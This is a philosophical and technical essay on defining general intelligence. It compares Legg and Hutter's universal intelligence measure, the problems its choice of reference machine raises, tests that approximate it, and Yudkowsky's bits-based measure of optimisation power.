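# Defining general intelligence: by what it achieves, or by what explains the achievement

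## What it means to describe or to explain with the word "intelligence"

People ascribe intelligence to one another, to other animals and, more recently, to machines, based on how well they reason, learn and solve problems. General intelligence is the kind that shows in many different tasks. Psychologists have built tests of intelligence for more than a century, and computer scientists hope to build machines that have it, but neither group has agreed on a definition. Some definitions equate intelligence with results, such as reaching goals in many settings. Others equate it with whatever produces the results, which might be an efficient way of learning, a capacity to predict, or a single cause behind many abilities. Sceptics hold that the word only describes or praises good performance.

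The disagreement appears even in ordinary remarks. Suppose a student solves nine of ten problems of a kind that nobody has taught her, and her teacher says she did it because she is intelligent. The teacher may mean only that she usually solves unfamiliar problems, in which case "intelligent" summarizes what she does. Or the teacher may be referring to an index calculated from her performance by a fixed rule. For example, a school psychologist may have averaged her scores on twenty short tests last spring and found her near the top of her year. Or the teacher may be referring to a cause, something about the student that was present before she saw the problems, that made her able to solve them, and that her classmates have less of.

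People switch between these readings without noticing. In *Does IQ measure cognitive capacity?*, a post for the research project Genetics and Human Agency, Turkheimer observes that someone who calls a person unintelligent often means not only that the person is doing badly now, but also that they lack the potential to do better. The speaker has then moved from description to explanation. Turkheimer draws a comparison with health, imagining a researcher who measures blood pressure, cholesterol and lung function across a population and averages each person's results into an "HQ". He expects that HQ would be heritable and would predict mortality and medical spending, but that people would not look for health centres in the brain or treat HQ as an inner quality that makes some people healthier than others. If he is right, an index can be heritable and predict a good deal without being a cause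 of anything.

### Summaries and hypotheses

MacCorquodale and Meehl (1948), in *On a Distinction Between Hypothetical Constructs and Intervening Variables*, put the difference more exactly. They were writing about theories of learning, but their point holds for any psychological term. An intervening variable, in their usage, is a quantity that a researcher obtains from measured quantities by a stated rule, with no claim about anything unobserved. Electrical resistance is an example, because to give the resistance of a wire is to say how many amperes a given voltage will drive through it. A hypothetical construct, such as "electron", refers to an entity or process that nobody has directly observed. Its meaning goes beyond the observations that support it. They called this excess "surplus meaning", a phrase borrowed from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach.

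A claim about resistance is true if the volts and amperes behave as stated, whereas a hypothesis about a hypothetical construct can be false even when all the observations agree with it. For example, a physicist can assume that a gas consists of small colliding particles and derive the law that pressure times volume stays constant at a fixed temperature, PV = K, but cannot derive the existence of the particles from that law.

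MacCorquodale and Meehl's main psychological example was "habit strength", a term in Clark Hull's theory of learning. Hull wrote it as a product of functions of four measurable quantities: the number of rewards (N), their amount (w), their delay (t), and the mismatch in timing between stimulus and response (t′). If the strength of the response, R, is proportional to habit strength, then R = Q(w, t, t′, N), and habit strength drops out of the equation. MacCorquodale and Meehl noted that grouping the factors differently would give 15 equivalent sets of such variables. Only convenience could decide between them. If Hull also meant that rewards leave a trace in the nervous system, he had added a hypothesis that could be false even if the equation fitted all the data.

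In the student's case, the summary and the index are both intervening variables. A teacher who uses the word in either way makes claims about her performance but none about her brain, so no discovery in neurology can refute him. A teacher who means a cause has to hold that the thing exists and that it was at work when she solved the problems, and his account of it has to fit the findings of neighbouring sciences. MacCorquodale and Meehl accepted unobserved entities as such, and thought that banning them would deprive science of a great deal of useful theory. They objected to theorists who introduce a word as a summary and then use it as a cause. For example, theorists introduce "libido" as a general name for sexual needs, then later describe it as flowing, being dammed up and turning into anxiety, although the nervous system has no channels that could carry it.

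A summary can still convey information about the world. Physicists can measure an electric current by the silver it deposits or by the needle it deflects, and the agreement between the two methods is an empirical fact that no definition guarantees. Likewise, anyone who uses "intelligent" to sum up a student's record in geometry, crosswords and chess implicitly predicts that students who do well in one tend to do well in the others.

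Psychologists have nonetheless wanted more than summaries, for a practical reason that Cronbach and Meehl (1955) explained in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. Suppose scores on a test correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The correlation is enough to predict sweating palms from the test. A counsellor, however, has to predict behaviour in situations for which no one has a correlation, and so must reason from some general attribute, such as proneness to anxiety, that the test and the new situation both involve. Cronbach and Meehl called such an attribute a construct. This is a good argument for wanting constructs, but it does not show that any particular one, including intelligence, exists.

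### Defining by effect and by mechanism

Definitions of intelligence differ in a related way. An effect-based definition specifies only the results a system gets, so the student is intelligent if she solves most unfamiliar problems, by whatever means. Under a mechanism-based definition, which specifies the process behind the results, she is intelligent if she can work out a rule from a few examples, regardless of the marks she gets.

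*More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering* gives a clear recent example of an effect-based definition. It is part of the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. It compares intelligences to engines. A rocket engine, an electric motor and a hamster's muscles have almost nothing in common inside, but they are all engines because they turn other forms of energy into motion. Likewise, an intelligence is anything that does the work of intelligence, which the companion divides into predicting events and steering them.

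A small game illustrates most of the terms that definitions by effect need. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) describes a player who guesses how many heads will come up when two 50-cent coins are tossed. The player keeps the coins if the guess is right and gets nothing otherwise. The player is the agent, the system that chooses actions. The environment is everything that responds to those actions, here the coins, the tossing and the payout. The goal is the outcome the agent pursues, here as much money as possible. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to guess one head every time, which is right in half the rounds. If the coins are biased, an intelligent agent will notice after some rounds and change its guess.

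It is unclear whether a thermostat that keeps a room at 20 degrees has the goal of doing so. Matuschak reports in *Rich Sutton*, a note on an essay by that AI researcher, that Sutton thinks a system has a goal when treating it as having one is a useful way to understand its behaviour. If so, an effect-based definition of intelligence depends on an observer's judgement about which systems have goals.

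A bit here means one halving of probability. Three fair coins all land heads with probability 1/8, which is three halvings, so that outcome is worth three bits. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, Yudkowsky (2008) wants to measure in bits how rare a result is among the possible ones, so that a system scores higher for hitting a smaller target.

"General" can mean that a system succeeds across a wide range of tasks, including new ones. Legg and Hutter illustrate this with chess. If someone changed the rules, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played against him, would be useless until people reworked it. Their formal measure, universal intelligence, takes this breadth to its limit by averaging success over all computable environments. "General" can also describe a single capacity used in many tasks. The psychologist Cyril Burt wrote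 of a general capacity that enters into everything a child says, does or thinks, and psychologists who treat g, the common factor in mental test scores, as a cause have the same idea. A system could succeed at many tasks without such a capacity, for instance by having a thousand separate skills.

Some writers use "intelligence" both to describe performance and to explain it. Legg and Hutter call intelligence the "effect" of capacities such as reasoning and planning, and add that quite different capacities, some of which humans may lack, could have the same effect. Shortly afterwards, in discussing a definition by the psychologist Arthur Jensen, they call it a very general ability that "affects many kinds of performance". Read strictly, this makes intelligence both an effect of those capacities and a cause of performance, though "affects" may mean only "shows up in". Sritriratanarak and Garcia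 (2023), in *On a Functional Definition of Intelligence*, have a similar difficulty. They want a definition of the "what" and not the "how", which a tester could apply from inputs and outputs alone. But they then break intelligence down into learning, knowledge and reasoning, and explain reasoning using an internal model of the world, which is neither an input nor an output.

### What the existing definitions are about

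*A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gathers 71 definitions: 18 from dictionaries and organisations, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. By a rough count, 19 define intelligence only by its results, and 13 of those come from AI researchers, 5 from psychologists and 1 from a dictionary or organisation. A typical one is the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's "achieving complex goals in complex environments". Another 14 combine results with faculties. The American Psychological Association's, for example, includes both adapting effectively to the environment and understanding complex ideas. Most of the rest define intelligence by faculties or processes. The psychologist N. E. Haggerty listed eight, from sensation to reasoning.

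Classifying the borderline cases differently could change these numbers by a few either way. For example, John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, defined intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. This definition is mostly about results, but it excludes any part of the success that doesn't come from computation. Reclassifying such cases would not eliminate the difference between the professions, which is too large. One likely reason for the difference is that psychologists mostly study one species, whose members share most of their machinery, so they can take for granted a list of human faculties that someone comparing a person with a program can't.

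Legg and Hutter think the disagreement is smaller than it looks, because learning, understanding and the other faculties are implicit in "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent without them would fail in many environments. They may be right, but this makes the faculties means to intelligence, whereas many of the psychologists considered them to be intelligence itself. Yudkowsky is harsher, dismissing the dictionary and psychological definitions on the same list as "mere black boxes containing human parts". His criticism applies to some of them. Lewis Terman, for example, defined intelligence as abstract thinking, which leaves abstract thinking to be defined. But it doesn't apply to mechanism-based definitions in general, since a process can be specified without using words for human abilities.

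### Two senses of "explanatory account"

An "explanatory account of intelligence" can mean an account that explains intelligent behaviour, such as the theory that a student solved a set of problems because she learns from fewer examples than her classmates. The phrase can also suggest a different view, that intelligence consists in creating explanations.

The physicist David Deutsch holds that view. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), he reserves "thinking" for processes that can create understanding, or explanatory knowledge, and takes human-level intelligence to be thinking in this sense. In one of his examples, an early human watches another cut a groove in some wood and gather dry kindling to put in it. To copy this novel and complex behaviour, the watcher has to guess what each action is for. A chess program, he argues, does not think, however strong it is, because its makers improved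 it by confining it ever more narrowly to a fixed goal. A thinking player could decide in mid-game to pursue the most interesting continuation instead of the winning one.

Neither idea implies the other. A psychologist might explain the student's success by her memory and never mention explanations. Someone else might use Deutsch's idea to define intelligence by its effects, counting any system that produces good new explanations as intelligent, whatever goes on inside it. Deutsch would reject this definition, because he denies that there is any fixed, testable criterion for a successful output. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he also argues that all thinking entities must create knowledge in fundamentally the same way, by conjecture and criticism. His thesis is therefore one candidate for the mechanism, alongside learning and prediction.

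### Tests for a definition

We cannot check a definition of intelligence against the facts as we can a claim about a physical object. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap faced the same problem with "probability". He proposed judging a scientific replacement for an everyday concept as more or less satisfactory by its similarity to the old usage, exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity. Wang (2019), in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, and Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, apply these criteria to intelligence.

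We can test whether a definition of intelligence is fruitful by asking whether it explains and whether it predicts. It explains if "because she is intelligent" gives a reason for the student's nine solutions rather than restating them. It predicts if applying it to her on Monday tells us something about how she will do with a new kind of problem on Friday.

The third question, which comes from similarity, is whether the definition picks out the right systems. Chen points out that the time someone takes to run 100 metres would be an exact and simple measure but would not define intelligence. Wang says a definition should not be so human-centred that it rules out non-human intelligence in advance, nor so broad that an ordinary sorting program qualifies. Hand, a philosopher of education, adds that a definition should not turn a sensible dispute into nonsense. Burt defined intelligence as innate,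 which would make it self-contradictory to claim that upbringing accounts for some of the differences in intelligence between people, though that claim is plainly coherent.

However, common usage does not settle what counts as intelligence. Cronbach and Meehl recall that Alfred Binet's intelligence test first won acceptance because its scores tended to agree with schoolteachers' judgements. By 1955, if a child had an IQ of 135 and three teachers complained that he was stupid, psychologists accepted the score and asked what was distorting the teachers' judgement or holding back the child's work.

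This last test is hard to apply when something other than intelligence produces the result or prevents it. A student may get her nine answers because her parents bought them, or because she had time to try every possibility, and a cleverer student may hand in a blank sheet out of boredom. Intuitions differ even about cases like these. Yudkowsky wants a definition that allows for creative shortcuts, and he counts grabbing the opponent's queen off the chessboard as one, at least in real life, where no rule forbids it.

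## Intelligence as success across many environments

The most fully worked-out definition of intelligence by what it achieves is universal intelligence, a measure that Legg and Hutter proposed in 2007. They began by looking for common features in ten definitions of human intelligence, most of them by psychologists. All ten describe an individual dealing with something outside itself. They refer to success, adjustment or profit, which presupposes a goal, and their emphasis on learning and new situations suggests that the individual can't know beforehand what it will face. Legg and Hutter used these features to define intelligence informally as the ability to achieve goals in many kinds of environment. Chen counts this way of defining intelligence among the closest to a consensus. However, the ten definitions agree partly because Legg and Hutter grouped them together for what they saw as a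 similar perspective.

Legg and Hutter deliberately leave open what goes on inside the agent, partly because different tasks call for different faculties and partly because they want powerful, flexible machines, and for that purpose it only matters how well a machine works. They accept the odd result that a gigantic lookup table of precomputed answers would count as highly intelligent if it performed well enough. Efficiency doesn't count either, except that an agent that learns from little experience will collect more reward. Wang builds limited resources into his definition, but Legg and Hutter reply that nobody would call a rat with human-level learning more intelligent than a person just because its brain was smaller.

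An intelligent agent can still fail on a particular occasion. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?" Anyone who answers yes gets the note, except that the questioner shoots whoever says yes to the thirteenth. By then a sensible player will be saying yes every time, while a player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say no and live. The sensible player still made the more intelligent choice, given what he knew. The measure therefore has to average over enough situations for such accidents to cancel out, and favour situations in which sensible guesses usually succeed.

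### The formula

The universal intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over every environment μ in a set E.

The agent π and the environment μ take turns. Given the history so far, π assigns a probability to each action the agent might take next, and μ assigns a probability to each observation and reward the agent might receive. Rewards are numbers between 0 and 1. They stand in for the goal, as treats do for an animal that doesn't understand instructions. Chess, for example, becomes an environment that rewards the agent for winning.

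V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in μ. Which agent has the higher total can depend on how many rounds are counted. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that soon earns 0.9 a round with one that explores for 80 rounds at 0.2 and then earns 1.0 a round. After 100 rounds the first has about 90 and the second 36, but after 1,000 rounds the first has about 900 and the second 936. The usual remedy is to discount later rewards at a fixed rate, but someone has to choose the rate, and it limits how far ahead the agent has reason to plan. If each round counts for 0.95 as much as the one before, that limit is about 20 rounds. Legg and Hutter instead allow only environments whose rewards can never add up to more than 1. Each environment then has its own schedule of rewards, for instance at most 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the second and so on, and V always lies between 0 and 1.

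E contains every environment of this kind that a computer could simulate, including those that involve chance. Legg and Hutter call this the largest reasonable choice, because nobody could run a test in an incomputable environment and no known law of physics is incomputable in the relevant sense.

Since E is infinite, its members cannot all have the same weight. The weights depend on K(μ), the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment μ. This is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment on a fixed reference machine. The reference machine is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any other computer's programs, given a suitable translator. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K because a short loop can print it, while a record of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly has a very high K because it has no pattern that would make a short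 program possible. Each environment has weight 2^(−K(μ)), which halves with each extra bit, so simple environments count most.

Legg and Hutter justify these weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people answer 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers but gives 58 as the fifth. Intelligence tests mark 10 as correct because their designers expect people to use the razor, and Legg and Hutter wanted their measure to reward agents, on average, for doing the same.

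The resulting order looks sensible for simple agents. Deep Blue scores very low because chess is only one environment and has a small weight. An agent that records which action has brought the most reward after each observation does better, because it can exploit some regularity in many environments. But it fails where the reward comes from alternating between two actions, because it doesn't remember its last action. An agent with a longer memory succeeds there but may still sit at the bottom of a playground slide, collecting a small reward for resting. An agent that looks two rewards ahead will climb, giving up the small reward for one round to get a much larger one in the next.

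AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, is at the top of the scale. It starts by giving every computable environment a prior probability of 2^(−K). As observations come in, it shifts belief towards the environments that fit them, then chooses the course of action with the highest expected future reward. AIXI has the highest score because its prior probabilities are exactly the weights in the formula. No computer can run it, because no program can calculate K in general. Legg and Hutter have kept this scale. They both contributed to *From AGI to ASI*, a 2026 Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, which places human-level AI and superintelligence on a continuum that ends in Universal AI, the theory built around AIXI.

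### A toy case

Suppose there are only three environments, with complexities of 2, 3 and 5 bits. Agent A is excellent in the first and poor elsewhere, while agent B is fair in all three.

| Environment | K | Weight | A's reward | B's reward | K on a second machine | Weight on the second machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.250 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 5 | 0.031 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.125 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 3 | 0.125 |
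| 3 | 5 | 0.031 | 0 | 0.6 | 2 | 0.250 |

On the first machine, A's score is 0.250 × 1.0 + 0.125 × 0.2 + 0.031 × 0 = 0.275. B's is 0.6 times the sum of the weights, or 0.244, so A is more intelligent by this measure. On the second machine, the first environment needs a long program and the third a short one, which swaps their weights. B still scores 0.244 but A falls to 0.056, so the ranking reverses even though neither agent has changed.

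A theorem about Kolmogorov complexity shows that switching machines changes K by at most the length of a translator that lets one machine run the other's programs. In some uses, this makes the choice of machine almost harmless. For example, when someone uses K to predict a sequence, a different machine adds at most a fixed number of errors, however long the sequence is. But changing K by a fixed number of bits changes the weights by a fixed factor. In the toy case, a shift of only three bits multiplies or divides a weight by eight, which is enough to reverse the ranking.

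### Choosing the reference machine

Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, showed how extreme the effect can be. He picks any environment and builds a universal machine that produces it from the one-bit program "1". Every other environment requires a program that begins with a long run of zeros. If the run has ten zeros, all the other environments have a combined weight of less than 0.001, so an agent's score is half its reward in the favoured environment plus a negligible amount. If the favoured environment is chess, Deep Blue gets nearly the highest possible score.

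Hutter himself proved a broader result with Jan Leike in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015). For any computable policy, even one of doing nothing, they construct a machine on which AIXI begins almost certain that the slightest departure from the policy will lead to hell, their term for a state of zero reward forever. While AIXI follows the policy, it sees the same things whether or not this belief is true, so it never corrects the belief. It departs from the policy only when the policy's expected future reward is close to zero. Suppose AIXI receives a reward of 1 for each binary digit it predicts correctly, and the policy gets only every third digit right. AIXI will follow the policy and receive 1/3 on average, although guessing by coin toss would yield 1/2.

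An AIXI built for one machine can therefore score arbitrarily close to the minimum on another, and any computable policy scores arbitrarily close to the maximum on some machine. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

Leike and Hutter prove that when the set contains all computable environments, no agent does at least as well as another in every environment and better in at least one. For any two agents that differ, some environment rewards the first agent's choice forever after the point where they first act differently and gives the second nothing, and another environment does the reverse. No agent therefore scores higher than another under every choice of weights.

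Legg and Hutter conceded in 2007 that changing the machine could alter the ranking. They suggested limiting the machine's complexity, and expected the choice among simple machines to matter little for highly intelligent agents. The machines in the proofs are contrived, but nobody has found a rule that picks out the natural ones. Markus Müller tried to rank universal machines by how briefly they can simulate one another, and proved that his method gives no stable answer. Requiring a short translator between the chosen machine and a standard one doesn't obviously help either. With a margin of 0.01, Leike and Hutter's dogmatic machine can run the standard machine's programs using a translator of only 7 bits, and the translator in the other direction is short if the policy is simple. The requirement also doesn't specify which machine is the standard.

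Dropping the preference for simplicity would be worse. Hibbard considers environments with a fixed, finite number of states that never return to an earlier state, and gives them all equal weight. He proves that every agent then has the same score, the average of the possible rewards, because in such a collection the past carries no information about the future. This is a version of the No Free Lunch theorems, which critics have cited against the idea of universal intelligence. Legg and Hutter answer that the theorems assume equal weights, whereas their measure gives simpler environments more weight. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, add that a bias towards simplicity is general enough to let an algorithm succeed in all "interesting" domains, meaning those with some structure to find. The reply works, but it implies that a measure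 must weight some environments more heavily than others to distinguish between agents, so the choice of weights is part of the definition.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging decisions across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason to give simpler environments more weight. Hibbard objects instead that short programs make good answers, but the programs in this measure are the exam questions, and harder questions should arguably count for more. Legg and Hutter had partly anticipated this objection by distinguishing complexity from difficulty. A very complex environment can still be easy if it gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. Weights over infinitely many environments must also eventually shrink towards zero, which Hibbard would avoid by setting a minimum and a maximum program length. He would also write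 the environments in an ordinary programming language with numerical operations, so that they resemble the physical world.

### Software, hardware and judge

In *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, Bennett (2023) attributes the trouble with reference machines to a deeper mistake, treating intelligence as a property of software. *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (Bennett, 2025) gives a compact version of the argument. Let f₁ be a program, f₂ the hardware that turns it into behaviour, and f₃ the environment, including the person who decides whether the system has done its job. Success is then f₃(f₂(f₁)). Changing the hardware or the judge can change the result even if the program stays the same, so claims about performance based on f₁ alone are pointless. Bennett calls the mistake computational dualism. Descartes had the pineal gland mediate between mind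 and body, and Bennett says AI researchers have replaced the gland with a Turing machine.

This criticism of the formula is only half right. Legg and Hutter define π by its actions, whatever produces them, and they say that π could be a human pushing buttons on a keyboard. So in Bennett's notation, π is closer to f₂(f₁), the program and hardware together, than to f₁. His argument is stronger against AIXI, which is pure mathematics but which people discuss as if it were a superintelligence they could switch on. His argument also shows that the formula's set-up ignores the agent's speed. The agent and environment take turns, and the environment waits as long as the agent needs for each action. A slow computer and a fast one running the same program therefore get the same score, although they could perform very differently in a world that doesn't wait.

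Bennett proposes adaptability instead. He defines a task as a combination of a body, an environment and a goal, and counts one system as more adaptable than another if it can complete all the tasks the other can and some more. This comparison requires no weights, but it leaves many pairs of systems unranked. For example, if one system can complete only the first of three tasks and another only the second and third, neither is more adaptable.

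### Tests that approximate the measure

Whether plausible machines disagree much in practice is an empirical question. Legg and Veness (2011) made the first attempt to answer it in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, using a test called the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ). Their reference machine runs BF, a programming language with eight symbols, plus a ninth instruction they added that writes a random symbol. The test generates random programs and treats each as an environment. Each extra bit of length halves a program's chance of being generated, so simple environments appear more often without anyone having to calculate K. An agent's score is its average reward over the sample.

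Legg and Veness discarded programs that ran for more than 1,000 steps in a single round, never read the agent's actions, or never produced output. They set rewards on a scale from −100 to +100 and ran each program twice, once with the rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random would average zero.

Legg and Veness compared six kinds of agent, using 10,000 samples in each test except for the slowest agent, MC-AIXI, a computable approximation to AIXI. In episodes of 100,000 rounds, the random agent scored zero, as intended. The others, from lowest to highest score, were Freq, which tracks only the average reward of each action; Q(0) and Q(λ), two standard learning algorithms; HLQ(λ), which adjusts its own learning rate; and MC-AIXI. Legg and Veness had expected this order. In shorter episodes MC-AIXI ranked lower because its complex model of the world takes longer to learn, but the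 order of the other agents didn't change. More planning effort consistently raised MC-AIXI's score, and a longer context helped up to a depth of about 8.

The agents also ranked in the same order when the number of symbols or the layout of the output changed. This is only mild evidence against the worry about reference machines, because the tests all used variants of a single simple machine and the agents differed greatly in sophistication. Legg and Veness call the result one data point. They also mention a related test, by Javier Insa-Cabrera and colleagues, in which people did no better than a simple learning algorithm, and suggest that its randomly patterned environments suited algorithms better than humans. Legg and Hutter had already wondered whether people would score lower than some machine-learning programs. If they did, it would be more natural to conclude that the weights favour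 the wrong environments than that humans are less generally intelligent than everyone thought.

The C-test, which José Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado devised in 1998, tests intelligence without interaction. The examinee predicts the next letter in a sequence. Levin's Kt, which adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length, measures the difficulty of each item. Unlike K, Kt is computable. Legg and Hutter criticised the test because the examinee only watches and predicts, so it never has to explore.

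*Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) revives the C-test with a language model as the reference machine. Programs are now prompts in plain English, such as "the weekdays backwards, interleaved with the months". The less probable the model finds a prompt, given the start of the sequence, the larger the prompt's size in bits. An item's difficulty is the size of the smallest prompt found that makes the model continue the sequence correctly, plus the logarithm of the number of tokens the model generates in the process. This measures the difficulty of the solution given the question, which addresses Hibbard's complaint about weighting questions as if they were answers.

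In a first battery of 151 sequences, 51 passed every check with Qwen3-14B, a small open model, as the machine. Twelve language models then took the test, and their success fell as difficulty rose, with a rank correlation of −0.79. Each model's ability, measured as the difficulty at which it succeeds half the time, correlated at 0.76 with an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from other benchmarks. For the strongest model, GPT-5.6-sol, the fitted success rate dropped below a third at 190 bits, and the hardest item was 380 bits. A weak model can therefore certify problems that much stronger models are likely to fail.

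The choice of reference machine still affected the results. With Qwen3-14B as the machine, Claude Haiku 4.5 kept a fitted success rate above two thirds up to 69 bits, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite only up to 59. With Phi-4, another small model, the limits were 59 bits for Haiku and 71 for Flash-Lite, so their order reversed, much as that of A and B does in the toy case. Phi-4 certified a different, smaller set of 38 items, and chance may account for some of the reversal. The frontier models remained well ahead of the smallest ones on both machines. Switching between reasonable machines therefore seems to preserve large differences in ability, but it can change the order of models that score close together.

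### A summary, with no cause behind it

In MacCorquodale and Meehl's terms, universal intelligence is an intervening variable, because it is calculated from expected rewards by a fixed rule. Unusually for a summary, it covers environments the agent has never met, much as a wire's resistance covers voltages that nobody has applied. A tester who has sampled 10,000 environments can therefore misjudge an agent's score, but only by misjudging how the agent would perform in the rest.

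Such a number can't explain much of the performance it sums up. On the first machine A's score is 0.275, of which 0.25 is its success in the first environment. Saying that A succeeds there because its universal intelligence is 0.275 would mostly be explaining the success by citing that same success. The same is true of Legg and Hutter's simple agents. One of them beats another in the alternating game because it remembers its last move, and the score only records the win.

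AIXI serves only to mark the top of the scale, though it may look like a theory of the missing mechanism because it has beliefs and revises them. Leike and Hutter point out that a program could come arbitrarily close to AIXI's score without forming any beliefs, by storing what AIXI would do in a long enough run of opening rounds. *On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) absorbs the measure into a broader one and leaves the mechanism equally open. It defines intelligence as generating new examples of a concept from given ones. Universal intelligence is then the case in which the concept is reward-maximising behaviour and the environment's rewards determine how good an example is.

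Adding everything into one number also assumes that a reward of 0.6 in one environment is worth the same as 0.6 in another, apart from the weights. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025) calls this a realist assumption, which suits people who think intelligence is a single quantity present in all intelligent systems. The formula, like Turkheimer's health index, would work equally well if no such quantity existed.

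## Intelligence as the power to steer towards unlikely outcomes

Legg and Hutter's measure takes the goal from the rewards the environment gives. In 2008 Yudkowsky proposed a measure that takes the goal from the agent and is based on how rare the agent's results are. His blog post *Optimization* (2008) starts with a Toyota Corolla, which contains roughly 10²⁹ atoms. Hardly any arrangement of those atoms is a car. Even shuffling only the air conditioner's parts would nearly always produce a car without air conditioning. The designers hit a tiny target in a huge space of possibilities, though not the best point in it, since other arrangements would be faster, safer or use less fuel. Yudkowsky calls the ability to hit such targets optimisation power.

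### The calculation

The measure needs a preference ordering and a baseline. The preference ordering ranks the possible outcomes as the system would, but does not measure how much better one is than the next. The baseline gives the probability each outcome would have if no optimiser acted. For a finite set of outcomes, *Measuring Optimization Power* (Yudkowsky, 2008) allows simply counting them, which is equivalent to giving each the same probability.

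To score an outcome x, add up the baseline probabilities of x and of every other outcome that ranks at least as high. Then take the negative base-2 logarithm of the total:

OP(x) = −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good as x).

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), which reviews this and related proposals, gives the example of an agent that achieves the second best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight, the best and the one achieved, are at least as good as the result, so the share is 1/4 and the score is 2 bits. The best outcome would score 3 bits and the worst 0. A result that random choice would match or beat only once in a million tries would score log₂(1,000,000), or about 20 bits.

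Yudkowsky uses logarithms because the probabilities are often extremely small. Someone rearranging the letters of a book at random would need far more than a trillion attempts to get a play as good as Shakespeare's. Logarithms also let the scores of independent results be added together. If one result has a probability of 1/4 and another 1/8, both together have a probability of 1/32, which is 2 + 3 = 5 bits. A chess program therefore scores a hundred times as many bits for winning a hundred games as for winning one, although it plays no better. Yudkowsky notes that Deep Blue's programmers only had to build the machine once, while the machine had to optimise each game separately.

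The ordering of outcomes also has to be consistent. In evolution, one variant of a gene can displace a second, which displaces a third, which displaces the first. Yudkowsky says nobody can interpret such a cycle as optimisation, because no outcome in it ranks above the others.

### Extra outcomes, rank and difficulty

Suppose someone adds eight worthless outcomes to the original eight. The agent still achieves the second best, but its score rises from 2 bits to 3 because two outcomes out of sixteen are now at least as good. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* avoids this by weighting each outcome by its default probability instead of counting all outcomes equally. If the new outcomes would never occur by default, they add nothing and the score stays at 2 bits. If they would occur half the time, the score is 3 bits, which is reasonable because the agent has avoided some real dangers.

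The measure also uses only the rank of outcomes, a weakness that a default distribution doesn't fix. Second place among eight equally likely prizes is worth 2 bits whether the prizes are £100, £99 and six of £1, or £100, £2 and six of £1. Armstrong (2012) objected in *How to measure optimisation power* that the bits measure how hard a solution is to find but not how good it is. He saw nothing to fear in an AI whose solution is ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one but only slightly better. Some readers replied that this was a virtue of the measure. If half of all solutions achieve at least 99% of the possible value, one bit is enough to get one of them, and another hundred bits can add almost nothing because the problem is easy.

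The reply is fair but incomplete, because ignoring how much outcomes are worth can also rank a worse action above a better one. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* scores an action by averaging the bits of its possible outcomes. Suppose three outcomes, equally likely by default, are worth 0, 3 and 4 to the agent. An action that guarantees the 3 scores log₂(3/2), or 0.58 bits. An action with an even chance of the 4 or the 0 scores either 1.58 bits or none, which averages 0.79. The gamble scores higher, although it is worth only 2 on average.

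Rarity is also a poor guide to difficulty. One of Armstrong's readers compared subtraction with finding values that make a complicated logical formula true, a problem for which nobody knew an efficient general method. We can choose one problem of each kind so that a random answer is equally likely to be right, and a pocket calculator then scores as many bits as a machine that can solve the far harder logical problems. A commenter on *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* gave the more extreme example of writing ten million binary digits so that no two neighbours differ. Only two strings qualify, all zeros and all ones, so success scores 9,999,999 bits, yet a few lines of code can achieve it. Writing ten million digits that play as a pleasant song scores fewer bits, because many more strings qualify, but it is much harder.

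Yudkowsky answered that the first task looks easy only because people see the short program at once. An agent that had to submit strings at random, and learned only whether each was right, would find it harder than the song. He argued that a more basic measure should not depend on what humans find easy. In his view, how easy a search space is depends on how easy it is to find an algorithm that searches it. But if so, the number of bits alone doesn't show even roughly how hard a task is, and an observer has to study the algorithms as well as the results.

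### Unlikely compared with what?

Yudkowsky interprets the score as the surprise an observer would feel at the result if they believed no optimiser was present. He often uses the example of a friend driving him to the airport in a strange city, where he can't predict the turns but can predict the destination. Suppose there are ten junctions with three exits each, and only one route leads to the airport. A car turning at random would get there once in 59,049 trips on average, so the friend's success scores about 16 bits.

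However, the passenger expects to arrive on time, not to be driven through random turns. Relative to that expectation, the arrival is so likely that it would count for almost no intelligence. To get the baseline, he has to ignore his belief that the friend is driving to the airport while keeping everything else he knows about cars and the city. That is easy enough in this case, but it is less clear what to ignore when the agent is a company or a cell, or when the observer doesn't yet know whether there is an agent.

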